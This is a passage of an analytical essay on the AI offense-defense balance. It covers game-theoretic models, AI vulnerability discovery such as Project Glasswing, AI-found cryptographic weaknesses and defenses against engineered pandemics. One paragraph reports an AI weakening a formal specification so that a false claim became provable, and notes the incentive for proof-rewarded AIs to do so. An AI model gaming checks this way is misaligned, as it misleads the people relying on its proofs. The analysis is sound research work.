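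Drones may be different because defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers one after another, so they might be able to fill the airspace. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and the argument assumes that the main defense against a swarm is another swarm.

People sometimes cite the war in Ukraine as evidence about the balance between offense and defense. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls the direction of the balance "genuinely unsettled" and notes that cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have arguably made massed armored assaults ruinous for the attacker. This favors defense, but it concerns drones against tanks and doesn't show what happens when millions of drones fight millions of others.

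Garfinkel and Dafoe separate three effects of new technology. It can create a new kind of conflict, as computers did with hacking. It can change the contest success function of an existing kind, as the machine gun did. Or it can leave the function alone and increase how much both sides invest. Their result covers only the third effect, but superintelligence would probably have all three. For example, an AI that designed a much better interceptor would change the function, and the model can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

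### Attack surfaces that keep growing

A defender can fully cover a set of targets only if the set is finite. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines how much the defense of AI systems against malicious inputs depends on this condition. The paper assumes that each round of testing has at least a fixed chance, ε, of finding each remaining weakness, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them. Under those assumptions, the defender eventually covers all N possible attacks, and does so within ln(N/δ)/ε rounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

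The number of testing rounds a defender needs grows slowly with the number of possible attacks. If each round has a 1% chance of finding any given attack, and the defender wants 99% confidence of finding them all, 1,000 possible attacks take about 1,150 rounds and a million take about 1,840. A defender who can keep testing can therefore manage a large number of possible attacks.

The result changes if the set of attacks keeps growing, for instance because the AI gains new tools or accepts longer conversations. Even if the defender eventually blocks each attack, there can still be at least one open at every moment, which is all a patient attacker needs.

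*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats unpatched flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. The paper finds that if AI speeds up the arrival of flaws, the attacks and the patching all by the same factor, successful attacks can increase more than proportionally. When the queue lengthens, a defender with limited capacity has less time for each flaw, while attackers have more targets. A related model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that the expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and the patching of them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) concludes that finding flaws faster is not enough if an organization cannot repair them faster.

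This is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe, who assume that no new flaws appear during the contest and say that defenders win in the long run only if they outpace new flaws. Their hopeful conclusion depends on that condition. Whoever owns a superintelligence and keeps adding new systems, factories and AI models is also adding places to attack.

The hopeful outcome also requires defenders to invest. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many companies barely invest in security, so a result about rising investment on both sides does not describe them. Spending by one side can also lead the other to spend more. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender who deploys more AI raises the attacker's return on AI, because the attacker has more deployed defense to wear down.

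### Why a middling balance may be worst

If AI does favor attackers, a bigger advantage may make states worse off only up to a point, as Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. In their model, states fare best when defense has a large advantage, worst in the middle, and somewhat better again when offense has a large advantage.

The model has two identical states. Each decides how much of its income to spend on arms and whether to attack. If there is a war, the loser disappears, and the winner takes the loser's resources and never has to arm again. An attacker with arms a, facing a defender with arms d, wins with probability ma/(ma + d), where m is the offensive advantage. Equal armies have equal chances when m = 1, but at m = 3 the defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance.

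When defense has a strong advantage, attacking is hopeless, so both states can stay safe with small armies. As m rises and that advantage shrinks, each state has to spend more to deter the other, which leaves less money for everything else. Eventually neither can afford enough arms to deter an attack, and war follows.

Once offense has the advantage, increasing it further improves matters in the model for two reasons. First, the size of an army starts to matter less than who strikes first. When m is 1, an attacker who doubles its arms raises its chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 67%. When m is 10, the same doubling raises it only from 91% to 95%, so countries have much less reason to arm heavily. Second, wars end sooner. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each of which has a 1/(m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate and leading to another. A war therefore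 takes an average of 11 operations when m is 0.1, two when m is 1, and 1.1 when m is 10.

Napoleon's campaigns illustrate both. In 1805 he attacked Austria at once with the 210,000 men he already had, because distances were short and armies could live off the land in central Europe. He took Vienna in just over two months. Russia was much harder to invade, so he spent half of 1812 assembling 685,000 men, the largest army Europe had seen, and lost most of them.

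Bressler and colleagues also describe Japan's age of warring states, when castles and unreliable armies made lasting conquest difficult and the fighting went on for more than a century. Siege cannons and professional armies then made conquest easier. Three successive warlords unified the country, and a long peace followed.

The paper attaches several cautions to this result. A strong defensive advantage is still the best case. Leaders have often expected quick victories and instead faced years of attrition, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. The result does not imply that conquering the whole world would be good, since oceans and mountains favor defense, and a bad regime with no rivals could entrench itself. States that can unite voluntarily get the benefits of unity without a war.

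The result also fails when an attacker would lose more than it gained even if victory were certain. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition, and when it holds, no state attacks, however strong offense is. They suggest that nuclear weapons may already put much of the world in this position.

The model measures welfare by adding up the payoffs of the two states, and the state that loses gets zero from then on. A quick conquest scores well partly because the winner inherits everything, even though the winner's gains would not make up for what the conquered people lost. The model also treats strong offense as a way to win with little loss and rule afterward. If the strongest offensive technology kills most people on both sides, the high welfare at the right-hand end of the U is out of reach. A single decisive war also settles little among Herd's thousand owners, because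 the winner still has to deal with the other 998.

### Whether anyone can measure it

These arguments are of limited practical use unless someone can estimate the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. They think critics have exaggerated how hard this is to estimate. In their approach, analysts estimate the ratio of forces one particular state would need to attack another successfully, as military planners already do, and don't have to label each weapon offensive or defensive.

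That may work for a particular pair of states, but claims about AI usually concern a whole era. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) gives reasons to think that nobody can infer the overall balance from the available technology. Several innovations usually arrive together, and there is no obvious way to combine their effects. In the nineteenth century, for instance, armies became far more mobile while rifles became far more lethal. The same innovation can also help attackers in one pair of states and defenders in another. Even a single weapon can be hard to classify. Experts disagree, for example, about whether faster tanks favor attack.

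Fearon instead proposes judging the balance by how long a period's wars lasted and how they ended. If they were long and indecisive, defense was dominant, and if they were short and ended in conquest, offense was. By this test, defense dominated Europe from 1648 to 1789, and offense was stronger between 1815 and 1914. Jervis's theory predicts more war in the second period, but there was less, and the wars were on average less bloody. Fearon argues that this is because a strong offense makes war a bigger gamble. An eighteenth-century king could fight over a border province with little fear of losing the throne, but after Napoleon a defeat could bring down the regime.

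Fearon still sees some value in the older theory. Neighboring states have fought far more often than distant ones, and the major powers have not fought each other since they acquired nuclear weapons. Both facts fit the idea that defense promotes peace, if secure nuclear forces count as defensive. The bigger drawback for AI is that Fearon's method can't be used until there have been several decades of wars to study.

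Fearon also distinguishes between one side having more power and a technology favoring offense, which arguments about AI often confuse. In 1940 Germany understood how to use tanks better than France did. That gave Germany more power, but it does not show that tanks favored offense, because Germany might have done just as well if France had attacked. An owner whose AI is three months ahead of everyone else's is in a similar position. Helping the others catch up makes them safer if the danger comes from that lead, but it creates more potential attackers if the danger is that attack beats defense between equals.

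### Whether it ever changes much

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes and that AI probably won't change it. The main evidence is a graph of the share of humanity killed in war each year since 1400. The share swings widely but has no long-run trend, even though weapons changed enormously. Tabarrok suggests this is because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the territory it takes, and a state that invents a devastating weapon has a strong reason to find a defense against it, because rivals will soon have the weapon too.

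*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths are a poor measure of the balance, since the First World War favored defenders but was one of the deadliest conflicts on the graph. Territory might be a better measure, and states have tended to grow larger. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. The essay adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no war killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people, but several in each century since have. A commenter disputed this, noting that the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but added little to the world total. On this view, wars look worse now because more of the world fights at the same time.

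The essay's more important reply is that even a short period of offensive advantage can be decisive. Many societies have lost everything to a stronger attacker, and it didn't help them if that attacker later faced an equal. Tabarrok's graph is compatible with this, since a flat average over six centuries can include many such defeats. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is also less reassuring because, if growth favors attackers first and defenders later, defenders benefit only if they survive the first period.

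The essay also argues that AI breaks the historical pattern. An AI that no longer needed human labor could poison the atmosphere without having to defend itself against the poison, so the pressure that made past attackers develop defenses would disappear. This argument is strong for misaligned AI but weaker for obedient AI, because its owners would need protection too. They would first need a shelter, or a vaccine in the case of a plague, and preparing one would be hard to hide for a whole population but much easier for a few hundred followers.

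### What the models leave out

Neither Garfinkel and Dafoe nor Bressler and colleagues consider an attacker who is indifferent to retaliation. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a single round, which ends when the attack succeeds or fails, so there is no retaliation. The states in Bressler and colleagues' model hold back because they might lose, or because even winning would leave them worse off. Nielsen's cultist does not care about either. A government might also care little about retaliation if it expected nobody to find out who had attacked. Threats add little against such attackers, so defenses have to stop the attack without much help from deterrence.

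New technology is another difficulty, because each contest success function describes one kind of conflict with a fixed list of targets, and saturation takes time. If AI invents a new means of attack every few months, the defender may keep returning to the left side of the curve, where growth helps the attacker. Faster defensive research would shorten these periods. The harm an attacker could do during one depends on the weapon.

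Attackers can also switch from one kind of conflict to another, which is Tyre's argument about the weakest front. The general version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can represent this if each kind of conflict counts as another place to attack. Their conditions then require saturation everywhere, so a defender that has secured its borders and software but cannot stop missiles remains exposed. They did not analyze attacks with pathogens or most forms of terrorism, and list both as subjects for later work. In biosecurity, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that finds offense already ahead and suggests that AI may widen the gap.

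## Software when attackers and defenders both have AI

Attackers and defenders already use AI against each other in software. Both sides search the same programs for flaws, sometimes with the same models, and each new model changes the contest within months. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then asked how better AI would affect each. Attackers need only one success and choose whom to attack and when, while defenders design the systems under attack and can observe everything that happens on them. Lohn concluded that AI would help offense in some respects and defense in others, with no single answer for the whole field.

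Optimists and pessimists about software disagree partly about timing. In the scaling model, attackers gain first and defenders later, and many on both sides are describing different stages of that process.

### Finding flaws before release

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, writes that he thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. He was responding to a scenario in which one AI becomes powerful enough to kill everybody while other people's defenses hardly improve. He accepts that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. But once such tools are widely available, developers can run them on every new version of a program before releasing it, and an attacker who searches later will find nothing left to exploit. Developers are also getting better at isolating programs from each other,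 which reduces the amount of code that has to be flawless.

Buterin expects some flaws to survive for two reasons. Human intentions are complicated, so a program can meet its specification and still not do what anyone wanted. And where security is not critical, companies will probably use cheap AI programming to write more code instead of safer code. Buterin thinks neither reason applies to systems that keep people alive.

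The evidence for this is thin. Buterin extrapolates from a falling rate of bugs in carefully written code, using figures from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. A better argument is that anyone who expects superintelligence to be overwhelmingly good at attack should also expect it to be very good at writing secure code. If 100 million superintelligent copies could not do that, Buterin writes, people should reconsider how powerful superintelligence is. This is a good reply to the scenario, but it assumes that defenders have comparable AI and that the people who run important systems install the code it writes.

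### What a proof covers

Testing can show that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property on every input in a defined range, and a computer checks each step. A proof can therefore rule out a whole class of errors.

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core whose roughly 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and in some cases had to patch a library before it could complete the proof.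 According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project.

Each proof covers only the property it states. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or mistakes that cause no memory error, such as showing one patient's records to another.

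In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe two ways a valid proof can fail to protect anyone. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of analysis, so they have an interest in showing that it takes expertise, but their examples are specific.

First, the proof may be about a model that does not match the program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the code that keeps copies of a database called Etcd consistent, it returned essentially a textbook description of the general method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Descriptions written by leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real code. The Anthropic and Theorem project reduced this risk by working on compiled code, which is what a machine runs.

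Second, the specification may not match what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI had to translate a deliberately false statement into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The AI made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. An AI rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the claim in similar ways instead of finding the bug.

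Verified code also runs on top of other software. The programmer behind the blog kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a memory error in the unverified software that ran it. The proof about zlib was still correct, but attackers can look for flaws in either layer.

Old systems are even harder to verify. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that a proof needs a precise mathematical account of what each expression in a programming language means. Older languages such as COBOL, which is still common, may not have one. Even when verified code exists, its intended users may not adopt it.

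Buterin could still be right, since he is describing where software could end up. AI has removed much of the work of writing proofs, and it may eventually also help people state what they want. But the large amount of existing software still has its flaws, and AI can now find them much faster.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At launch, Anthropic reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. The partners included Nvidia, Google, Amazon Web Services and Apple (Field 2026, *A new Anthropic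 model found security problems*).

Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the company imposed the restriction because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Such arrangements also let private companies decide who gets protection first.

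Anthropic reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after a month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

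Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and that period had only just begun. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Later figures suggest that the early date was not the main problem. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives 97 fixes for 1,596 reports of all severities in May, or about 6%. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger five months after the project began and found 202 fixes. Maintainers had received another 2,096 reports without a confirmed fix, which puts the share fixed at about 9%. VulnCheck's headline figure, that only 0.8% of findings had been fixed,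 understates the maintainers' performance because more than 90% of the findings had never reached them.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they do not have to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report. Anthropic says that customers of Claude Security, a tool based on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. According to The Next Web, the software company Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches.

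Critics objected to how much the public had to take on trust. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it "a fantastic PR move", complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and denied that Mythos was better at finding them than other models. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) criticized Anthropic for publishing no steps for reproducing the results and for expanding the program before anyone had verified them, while preparing to sell shares to the public. The assessment also reported that cheap public models could reproduce the showcase results.

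The complaint about secrecy is hard to resolve because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But the model did have an outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reports found it to be the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Anthropic also accepts part of the critics' claim, saying that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

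If the critics are right that cheaper models do just as well, withholding Mythos protected people less than Anthropic hoped, and the need to repair software was even more urgent. If they are wrong, defenders' head start was still short. Barry estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which would put a freely downloadable equivalent in October or November 2026, assuming the same lag applies to a model that Anthropic never released to the public. When VulnCheck counted, nobody had yet checked most of the flaws Mythos had found in open-source projects.

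### Organizations that repair slowly

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about this interval. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they believed organizations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among those at risk. The signatories expected attacks to become more frequent and more complicated in the months ahead. They also thought AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes them on using this "defenders' window".

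Many organizations are badly placed to use it because they depend on old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. Murphy and Stone call these trailing-edge organizations. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

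This neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. Murphy and Stone argue that vulnerable companies have always far outnumbered the people skilled enough to attack them. An attack needed human judgment at many stages, well-paid software jobs drew away much of the talent, and some attackers went to prison. A small firm with little worth stealing could expect criminals to ignore it. Companies also rarely have to pay for the harm a breach does to their customers, so they have less reason to prevent one.

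AI removes much of the need for skilled labor in attacks, which makes more firms worth attacking. It also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use. Murphy and Stone therefore think slow organizations will have to fix flaws faster than even the best defenders do today. They expect many of these organizations to invest only after an attack has done serious damage.

Small organizations get some protection from large ones. A clinic that uses a well-known browser benefits when the browser's developer fixes a flaw, as long as the clinic installs the update. But Murphy and Stone note that many firms also run software of their own that no large company maintains. Small organizations are also a problem for Buterin's claim that the remaining flaws will be in places that don't matter much, because hospitals and local water companies run some of the systems that keep people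 alive. Lohn points out that state and local authorities manage most critical infrastructure in the United States.

Superintelligence would probably do much of the work that delayed repairs in Project Glasswing. It could check reports and write and test patches faster than any volunteer. The owner of an old hospital system would still have to agree to the change, and might reasonably refuse to risk an interruption. Attackers can use methods that fail nine times in ten, but a hospital cannot install updates that crash its systems that often.

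### When faster repair is worth more

Majumdar and Chavan use a second model to study how a defender should divide a limited budget. The defender invests first, and an attacker then decides how hard to search. They wrote the model for AI systems, but its structure would fit other software. The defender can invest in "discovery", which means finding and fixing flaws faster, before an attacker uses them, or in "repair", which means ending a break-in faster once it has happened. A flaw that somebody has found but not yet fixed, like most of those in Project Glasswing, still counts as open.

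The attacker gives up once the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches a threshold. Quick repair helps deter attacks because it leaves the attacker less time to profit from a successful one.

Suppose a defender takes a month on average to find and fix a flaw and a month to end a break-in, and attackers would give up only if the defender did both four times as fast. Under the model's formulas, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, and each flaw leads to about 23 days of compromise on average, counting flaws that lead to no break-in. Finding and fixing flaws twice as fast cuts the success rate to 65% and the average to 19 days. Ending break-ins twice as fast also cuts the success rate to 65%, but it cuts the average to 10 days because each break-in is half as long.

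More generally, the formulas imply that when discovery is at least as fast as repair, a small increase in the repair rate prevents more harm than an equal increase in the discovery rate. This can be true even when discovery is slower, if the defender is far from deterring attacks. The comparison leaves out costs, so a defender that can speed up discovery much more cheaply may still do better by spending on discovery. It also assumes that harm grows with the length of a break-in. Quick repair would do little against an attacker who can do all the damage in the first minute.

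If AI makes searching ten times cheaper for the attacker, the product of the defender's two rates must be ten times as high to deter it, which means doing both about 3.2 times as fast. Majumdar and Chavan also show that a defender may not want to pay for complete deterrence, and that the less it stands to lose, the sooner it will stop investing. This fits the companies Murphy and Stone describe, whose customers bear much of the cost of a breach. But the defender's decision also depends on its own costs. If AI makes discovery ten times cheaper for the defender too, deterrence is as good an investment as before.

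*The Adversarial Discount*, which earlier showed how defensive spending can raise the attacker's return on AI, also considers a defender with many systems to protect. It finds that if each system's warnings help only that system, the protection of each one shrinks toward zero as the number of systems grows. If a warning from one system is just as useful for detecting attacks on all the others, the attacker gains nothing from having more targets.

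A company can combine warnings from its own systems, but it cannot see whether the same campaign is also hitting its competitors. The paper argues, without a formal derivation, that companies will spend too much on private defenses and too little on sharing warnings, because private defenses work partly by sending the attacker to somebody else, while shared warnings help even those who contributed nothing. Sharing helps less when an attacker corrupts a supplier's software, because the corrupted software reaches the supplier's customers automatically and warnings can help only with what the attacker does next.

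### Replacing cryptography

In these models, defenders can eventually repair any flaw they find. Repairs take much longer when the flaw is in the mathematics of an encryption method that many different systems use.

In the first example, from July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The finding affected no systems in use, so nobody had to replace anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought this was the best possible time for AI to become good at finding cryptographic weaknesses. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and could test the new methods before depending on them.

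By December the problem also affected cryptographic methods already in use. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum standards "immediately". It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies supported the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

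Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. Both companies had told the government first, and they said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the government's post-quantum standards did not have these weaknesses. They are withholding their methods, and they now plan to switch to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

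They did not name the affected methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government would say whether the discoveries break any standard completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Without these details, rumors spread, including claims that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the main families in use.

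Secrecy gives defenders time, but other researchers also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could probably do it too. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by noting that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

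The replacements may have weaknesses too. Anthropic had recently published separate research on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Johnson reports that these weaknesses were not serious enough to abandon the algorithms, and that the NSA has announced no plan to drop ML-KEM, the one it intends to use. But an organization that takes ten years to change its cryptography would be vulnerable if AI found a serious flaw in the new method after five. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes that the ability to swap algorithms quickly is now a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them.

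Even a quick switch cannot protect encrypted data that has already leaked. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means. If a hospital adopts the new standards in 2027, any records intercepted in 2026 will still have only the old encryption.

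## An engineered pandemic against AI-built defenses

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and delivered, and the recipient's immune system then needs days or weeks to respond. Meanwhile, the pathogen copies itself, so an attacker who starts a few infections needs no factory or army to reach everyone else, and has to succeed only once. This is why people often call biology the hardest domain to defend.

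*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) rates biology "strongly offense dominant" and cyber conflict only moderately so, though it calls its ratings speculative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is more guarded. It notes that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and that several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. But early studies found that AI gave people little or no practical help, while a later one found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks. Some experts think the need for equipment, regulated materials and difficult laboratory work would still stop most novices.

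Superintelligence would presumably lower some of those barriers. In *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) warn that even without superintelligence, tens of thousands of people could within years be able to create especially dangerous pathogens. Biology would then resemble Herd's world of many owners, where the least typical owner matters most.

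### Buterin's arithmetic

In his response to *AI 2027*, Buterin disputes a scenario that ends with an AI releasing quietly spreading bioweapons in major cities and killing almost everybody. He thinks defenders with good AI of their own could prevent such a clean victory.

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. If defenses push the number below 1, outbreaks shrink and die out. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, estimates usually run from 12 to 18. Vitalik Buterin suggests that better air could cut transmission 4-fold, immediately telling infected people to quarantine 3-fold, and even a crude boost to the immune defenses of the airways 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, lowering a reproduction number of 15 to about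 0.8.

The factors are rough guesses, and the result depends heavily on how much of everyday life each measure reaches. Suppose clean air covers only half of transmission, because the other half happens in homes and cars. The covered half falls to a quarter and the other half is unchanged, so 62.5% of transmission remains. The factor for clean air drops from 4 to 1.6, and the combined factor drops from 18 to 7.2. The reproduction number is then about 2.1, so the disease spreads.

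Even if stronger equipment stopped every infection in the covered half, the reproduction number would still be about 1.7, and the outbreak would keep growing. With Buterin's other two factors unchanged, clean air would have to cover about 93% of transmission to bring the number down to 1.

Partial coverage does slow an outbreak, which gives people more time to respond. At a reproduction number of 15, one case leads to about 760,000 new infections in the fifth round of transmission, compared with about 40 at 2.1. But if people do nothing with the extra time, a standard epidemic model implies that about four-fifths of the population will eventually catch the disease even at 2.1.

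### Clean air and germicidal light

Ventilation dilutes the pathogens in a room, filters trap them, and ultraviolet light inactivates them. One kind of ultraviolet lamp shines across the top of a room, above people's heads. Another, called far-UVC, uses a wavelength that barely penetrates skin and eyes, so it can shine on an occupied room. Lerner and colleagues favor such measures against engineered pathogens because people spend about 90% of their time indoors, and because clean air works against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. Cleaning the air also doesn't reveal to attackers which pathogen the defenders fear most.

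Engineers compare these methods by how many times an hour ventilation would have to replace a room's air to have the same effect. High-risk hospital rooms usually get 12 air changes an hour. In one test chamber, far-UVC was equivalent to 35 air changes an hour against an airborne bacterium, while staying within a conservative exposure limit. Memic, Cadnum and Donskey (2025) found in *Efficacy of an upper room ultraviolet-C (UV-C) technology* that upper-room and far-UVC lamps removed similar amounts of an airborne test virus.

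Trials in real buildings have been much less impressive. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the shared areas of four Australian care homes, alternating six-week periods with ultraviolet devices on and off for about two years (*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*). Each zone averaged 3.81 respiratory infections per period with the devices on and 4.17 with them off, a 9% difference that could easily be chance. A second analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, found 12% fewer infections per week.

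CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes* reports on a British randomized trial in which 48 nursing homes with portable air filters did no better than 47 without them. Critics replied that the trial mostly tested small filters that were often off. A home counted as compliant if its filters ran 20% of the time. Staff usually chose the lowest setting because of the noise, and one resident switched off the nearest filter to save electricity. Two outside experts calculated that the filters cleaned the air once or twice an hour, when the recommended rate is five times.

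The most striking result comes from a Danish study, *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026), which found 88% fewer hospital-treated infections in a care home with far-UVC lamps in its common rooms than in homes without lamps. But the study did not assign homes at random, and only one home had this arrangement. Another home, which also had lamps in residents' own rooms, had only 31% fewer infections, a difference that could be due to chance. More light should not protect people less, and Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern suggests bias or statistical noise. The lamp manufacturer is also listed among the authors' affiliations.

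Clean air has to prevent 75% of transmission to reach Buterin's factor of 4. These trials give no good reason to expect that much. They don't rule it out, because residents could still catch infections in rooms without devices, and cleaning the air across a whole city might prevent more transmission than cleaning it in a few corridors.

MRC-IDE's *Blueprint final report*, by epidemic modelers at Imperial College London, simulates that larger case. In the simulation, far-UVC covers up to 80% of the space in schools, workplaces and leisure venues, but none in homes. With effective lamps in the riskiest places, this could prevent an epidemic of a flu-like disease with a reproduction number of 1.5. For a disease like Covid, with a reproduction number of 2.5, even the best combination simulated failed to prevent an epidemic, though it lowered the peak by up to about 60%. A weapon as contagious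 as measles would be far harder to stop this way.

Clean-air technology is still mostly at the research and pilot stage in 2026. SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) puts US government spending on new clean-air technology at $150 million. Hospital authorities in Winnipeg and British Columbia have signed letters of intent to test upper-room lamps across whole facilities, according to CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026).

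Covering a country would cost far more. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped* discusses an estimate of $120 billion to $420 billion for cleaner air in US public buildings. A skeptic there guesses that, on a narrow definition of "public", those buildings account for less than 10% of transmission. Far-UVC also costs $10,000 to $20,000 a year to run for 1,000 square feet. Its long-term safety is uncertain. The only long-term human study that Lerner and colleagues found followed six eye doctors for a year, with about seven hours of exposure a week. The lamps also create ozone, which has to be removed with ventilation or carbon filters.

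### Detecting an unknown pathogen

Standard PCR tests look for a known genetic sequence. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and software searches for anything new or rapidly becoming more common. Buterin argues that with enough of this sequencing, a weapon could not spread around the world undetected, even if the attacker released several agents that were dangerous only in combination.

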